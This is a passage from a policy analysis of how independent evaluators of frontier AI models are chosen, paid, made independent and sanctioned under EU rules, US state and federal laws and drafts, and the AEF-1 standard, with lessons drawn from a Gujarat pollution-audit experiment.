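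The Act gives these evaluators access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A draft of more detailed rules would add model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access the provider's own employees have, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which welcomed the change. An expert with that access could hash the weight file on a live server; private evaluators can do this only if the developer agrees. A provider that refuses access, or answers a formal request with misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

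The voluntary Code of Practice covers evaluators that the developer chooses. A signatory must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one or an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, has found nobody suitable. Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are assessing, experience testing models and adequate information security. They must also not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management.

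Financial dependence is hard to define when the signatory pays the evaluator. An evaluator that earns 70% of its income from one developer is much more dependent than one that earns 5%. In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The experts suggested clarifications to the scoring system and to the criteria for financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The workshop report, published in October, gives the Office's current views, which may change. A published score would help a regulator compare evaluators, but it wouldn't amount to accreditation unless someone also watched them work.

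The Code does require a small part of a custody record. The developer's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks, but the developer draws these samples itself. If 5% of the 2,500 transcripts in the running example had a visible fault, five samples would include a faulty one about 23% of the time, compared with 95% for the 60 samples discussed earlier.

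### American laws and drafts

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an audit and publish a summary (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). California and New York had no such requirement when Illinois acted (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

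The developer hires the auditor every year. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor also needs "demonstrated competence", a phrase quoted in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Accreditation might be one way to demonstrate it, but the law doesn't require a certificate.

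The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. However, DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see that copy. Officials who doubted an audit might therefore know that the evidence exists but have difficulty obtaining it. The audit also concerns compliance with the Act, so an auditor could confirm that a developer followed its published procedures without checking whether 62% was the right score.

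California's two September laws set standards for verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators. A regulator can use the registry to confirm that an evaluator exists, but an entry is evidence of competence only if officials check for competence before adding a name.

The most detailed American text is a discussion draft, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), written in June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require CAISI's director to license "independent verification organizations". Applicants would submit their proposed tests and methods, and the director would have to find that they were independent of the AI industry and that every part of their plan was adequate. This would make the government an accreditation body, though the draft doesn't mention watching applicants carry out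 a test.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed organisation to audit them within a year, with further audits every six months. They would have to give the auditor unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. The audit report would list any material limits on access and end with a signed certification that it was accurate and omitted nothing material, and that the organisation was qualified and free of conflicts. Developers and auditors would each keep the report and its supporting materials, presumably including transcripts, for at least five years, and the director could see both. The draft doesn't require hashes, timestamps or a list of discarded runs, so a false file could still meet the retention rule.

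The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This could displace the Illinois audits. On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its first cosponsors. The bill includes independent audits (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

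In September, companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, which signed it, describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord doesn't define who qualifies, so each company can use its own criteria. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise, including an understanding of how tests go wrong, and who don't own equity in the company or depend on it. Its list of evaluators includes the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Accenture's inclusion is hard to reconcile with the Evaluator Forum's September letter, which says embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

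| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Accreditation | Custody record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Law | No; the Commission applies its own criteria | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | No; the AI Office has proposed scoring evaluators | Partly: samples of inputs and outputs |
| Illinois audit law | Law; audits start in 2028 | No; "demonstrated competence" | No; the developer keeps the audit report |
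| California's September laws | Signed | Standards and a registry; no known accreditation requirement | None known |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | A federal licence | Partly: supporting materials for five years |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | No | No |

### AEF-1, clause by clause

Evaluators have written a more specific standard for themselves, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. It sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist. The non-profit research group Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to develop AEF-1, groups the standard's conditions under five headings.

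*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the minimum access an evaluator needs as open-ended querying of the model, and the ideal as access to its internals. The evaluator also needs enough time, and enough computing power for exploratory and repeated tests. SecureBio asks for a snapshot of the model close to the one customers will get, and another without safety training or filters. It names the configurations it received and states in its public report whether the access was too limited to support a judgement.

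The conflict-of-interest conditions bar the developer from having "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts, including certain shareholdings and any staff who also work for the developer or its direct competitors. SecureBio accepts payment for some assessments and declines it for others, but its fees never depend on the findings.

Analytic autonomy means that the evaluator chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the text. The developer can read SecureBio's report before publication and identify confidential business information. Under the transparency conditions, the report should give enough detail to interpret the result. SecureBio reports the tests, scaffolds, tools, settings, model configurations and dates of access, which covers much of the custody record.

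The evaluator may withhold dangerous details and protected intellectual property. Developers can't use redactions to hide a poor result, and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. For example, a developer could remove the text of a question about a pathogen but not the model's score on it.

These conditions address interference by developers, and an evaluator that meets them will probably produce a more honest report. But AEF-1 involves no accreditation body, and its headings don't include sealing the record. Evaluators also fill in the checklist themselves, so a dishonest one could falsely claim to meet every condition.

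AEF-1 also assumes that the evaluator has been given adequate access. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects to see who controlled the necessary computing, data, funding and model access. Teams that designed their own tests but depended on others for these resources were at most partly independent. The researchers treat free credits from a provider as weaker support than a grant, because the provider may be able to withdraw them. The sample consists of projects visible in public documents, so it can't show how common the problem is, but evaluators elsewhere also rely on developers for models and tokens.

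### Job offers, donors and future access

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has criticised the Forum in two posts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. People involved in the project then pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), his reply of 3 December, argues that the standard has serious gaps.

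The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, recently finished a consulting contract there or has a job offer from it could truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's recent assessment of Anthropic, because one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. METR had disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures. Under its conflict policy, METR also considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust the assessment materially less. That test is broader than the checklist, but METR applies it to itself.

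This gap looks easy to close, since AEF-1 could ask about the past four years and any current job discussions. Barring everyone with such a history would exclude many people who learned to test frontier models at a developer. American heart associations let a panel member with a relevant tie join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator could similarly let a former employee of the developer explain its systems, but not mark transcripts or sign the report.

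Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the assessor but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. He points out that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's influence would tend to make a report harsher, so a regulator shouldn't assume that conflicts always favour the company under test.

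The criticism about donors is harder to assess. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, so an evaluator could refuse all payment from developers and still depend on someone whose wealth rises with the developers' share prices. His evidence is a map of relationships, and he doesn't identify a finding that a donor changed. METR did publish its view that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. That one finding doesn't show that METR is free of influence, but it is evidence that these ties don't always produce flattering reports. Evaluators could reasonably ask any donor that supplies more than, say, a tenth of their budget to declare its AI holdings, and publish the answers.

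His most serious objection is that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. An evaluator may soften a report because it wants to be invited to test the next model. This can happen without any threat, so there is nothing to disclose. In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum called for "far more work" beyond AEF-1, and the letter's conditions on retaliation and funding partly address this problem. But secure funding doesn't give an evaluator the right to return. That would require a legal right of access, or someone other than the developer choosing who tests the next model.

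### Who picks the evaluator and who pays

Developers currently choose most of their evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes third-party assessments as a practice its member companies use "where appropriate". Letting the developer choose is quick, and it can match an unusual model with a specialist. But it also makes the developer the customer, so an evaluator known for low estimates of dangerous capability may win more work.

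A contract can reduce this pressure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before the review begins, so that a developer can't restrict access once an evaluator finds something worrying. The paper also warns that a developer with too much control over the evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment. Such terms protect the current review but have little effect on whom the developer hires for later ones.

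Developers could instead pay into a common pool. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund modeled on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. No single developer could then withhold payment because it dislikes a report. But if each developer still chooses its own evaluator, developers can pick lenient ones and have the pool pay them.

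The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes taking decisions about who evaluates and who pays away from the developer. Congress would create a clearinghouse, overseen directly by the government, to accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. The proposal gives private auditors the technical work partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies.

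Because the fees would be voluntary, a developer that disliked its auditor could leave the scheme, and the clearinghouse might be lenient with the largest contributors to keep them. A levy on every developer above a size threshold would avoid this, but it would need a law.

| Model | Who chooses | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire, as in Illinois and the federal draft | Developer | Developer | Lenient evaluators may get more work |
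| Unpaid access, as in METR's work at Anthropic | Developer and evaluator | Donors, sometimes with free tokens from the developer | Donors' interests and the wish for future access |
| Pooled fund | Depends on the scheme | All contributing developers | Doesn't help if each developer still chooses |
| Clearinghouse | A neutral body | Participating developers | Developers can leave if fees are voluntary |
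| Government testing | Government | Taxpayers | Political pressure and a limited number of testers |

Neutral assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. If only three can test for biological risks and one is lenient, a random draw will still pick the lenient one a third of the time. But that evaluator will no longer get extra work by being lenient, so it will have much less reason to be.

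### The audit experiment in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when polluting factories stop choosing and paying their auditors. State rules required certain plants to hire an environmental auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with that regulator for two years and published the results in 2013. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants they studied to a reformed system.

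Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. In a procedure called a back-check, technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the auditors and repeated about a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. In the reformed group, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so incompetence alone does not explain the old figures. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard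 deviations on average. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

This is strong evidence that the auditors' incentives mattered. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the reformed group received all the changes at once. A clearinghouse that copied the random assignment but left out the back-checks might get a much smaller improvement.

Most AI tests have no pass mark, whereas a plant's smoke has a legal limit. The developer also controls the AI model, whereas a second team can measure the same chimney. The AI market has few evaluators, and some care more about their scientific reputation than about repeat business. The share of false reports could therefore be far lower than in Gujarat, but nobody has measured it.

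Pass marks would make the comparison closer. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that solved at least 60% of a dangerous test. A developer would want its evaluator to find a score below 60%. A regulator could look for an unusual number of scores just under the line, as in Gujarat. With only a few frontier models a year, a clear pattern might take a long time to appear, and retests would give the regulator evidence sooner.

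### What happens after a false report

Older fields punish false test results in several ways, but few of these penalties yet apply to AI evaluators.

| Sanction | Example from another field | Position for AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disqualification | The FDA can disqualify a toxicology laboratory | No general system; the federal draft would allow loss of a licence |
| Loss of accreditation | ANAB withdrew the Washington forensic laboratory's accreditation | Little or nothing to withdraw, since capability and safety tests seem to have no accredited laboratories yet |
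| Liability for false statements | A jury convicted former staff of Industrial Bio-Test | Ordinary fraud and false-statement laws |
| Regulator's retests | Back-checks in Gujarat | The EU can evaluate models itself, but has no programme of random retests |

The FDA can disqualify a toxicology laboratory if its violations of the rules damaged the validity of its studies and milder measures, such as a warning, haven't worked or probably won't. The agency can then exclude the laboratory's studies from applications unless the applicant shows that the violations didn't affect them. A drug company could lose years of work by choosing a dishonest laboratory, so it has a reason to check. An AI regulator could give developers the same incentive by refusing any result from a disqualified evaluator, including results already on file, so that the developer would have to pay for a new test.

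The federal draft's grounds for revoking a licence are broader. The director would have to revoke it if an organisation failed to follow its plan in a way that materially impaired its work, lost its independence, or used methods that technology had made obsolete. The director would also have to revoke it if models the organisation had verified didn't achieve acceptable risk mitigation. Read literally, that last ground could take the licence from an honest and careful evaluator because of a danger nobody knew how to detect. Evaluators might respond by refusing to verify the riskiest models.

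In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. This general law could cover a report submitted to CAISI, but it usually wouldn't cover a false blog post. The EU's fines apply to model providers, so an evaluator that invented transcripts without the provider's knowledge wouldn't face them.

The federal draft would forbid auditors from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting material facts, but its civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day apply only to developers. An auditor that lied could lose its licence and be prosecuted under the general law.

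The draft would also protect licensed auditors from most lawsuits. If a model they had audited caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the auditor only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. An auditor that lied about a model would be immune if the model then caused $2 billion of property damage but hurt nobody. There is a case for some protection, because a ten-person non-profit can't insure itself against a disaster on that scale. But it seems unnecessary to protect deliberate lies, which the draft could exclude without exposing auditors to claims over honest mistakes.

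The draft would let the director order an extra audit to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This is the closest American counterpart to a back-check. But the developer itself would obtain the audit, and the draft doesn't require a different organisation to carry it out. In the EU, the AI Office could appoint its own experts to repeat a test, but Article 92 limits its evaluations to questions of compliance or systemic risk. Neither text provides for rechecking reports at random, so an evaluator could guess that nobody would recheck an unremarkable result.

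How often a regulator needs to retest depends on the penalty. If an evaluator reports 62% for a model that actually solves 57%, a full retest of 2,500 attempts will expose the difference at least 95% of the time. A regulator that retests one report in five will therefore catch this lie about 19% of the time. For the evaluator to lose on average by lying, the penalty must exceed about five times what it gains from the lie. If the regulator retests only one report in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain.

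Small evaluators couldn't pay a fine of ten times the value of a large contract, but losing their right to work would cost them all their future income. Disqualification is probably the more credible threat, and it works best alongside random retests, which needn't be numerous. If ten developers each filed two reports a year, retesting one in five would mean four retests a year.

A failed retest wouldn't show whether the evaluator, the developer or a faulty program was to blame. A regulator could first order both sides to open the sealed record. It could then require a correction for an honest error and reserve disqualification for altered evidence or repeated failures. If an evaluator lost its licence for every mistake, staff who found one after publication would have a strong reason to keep quiet.
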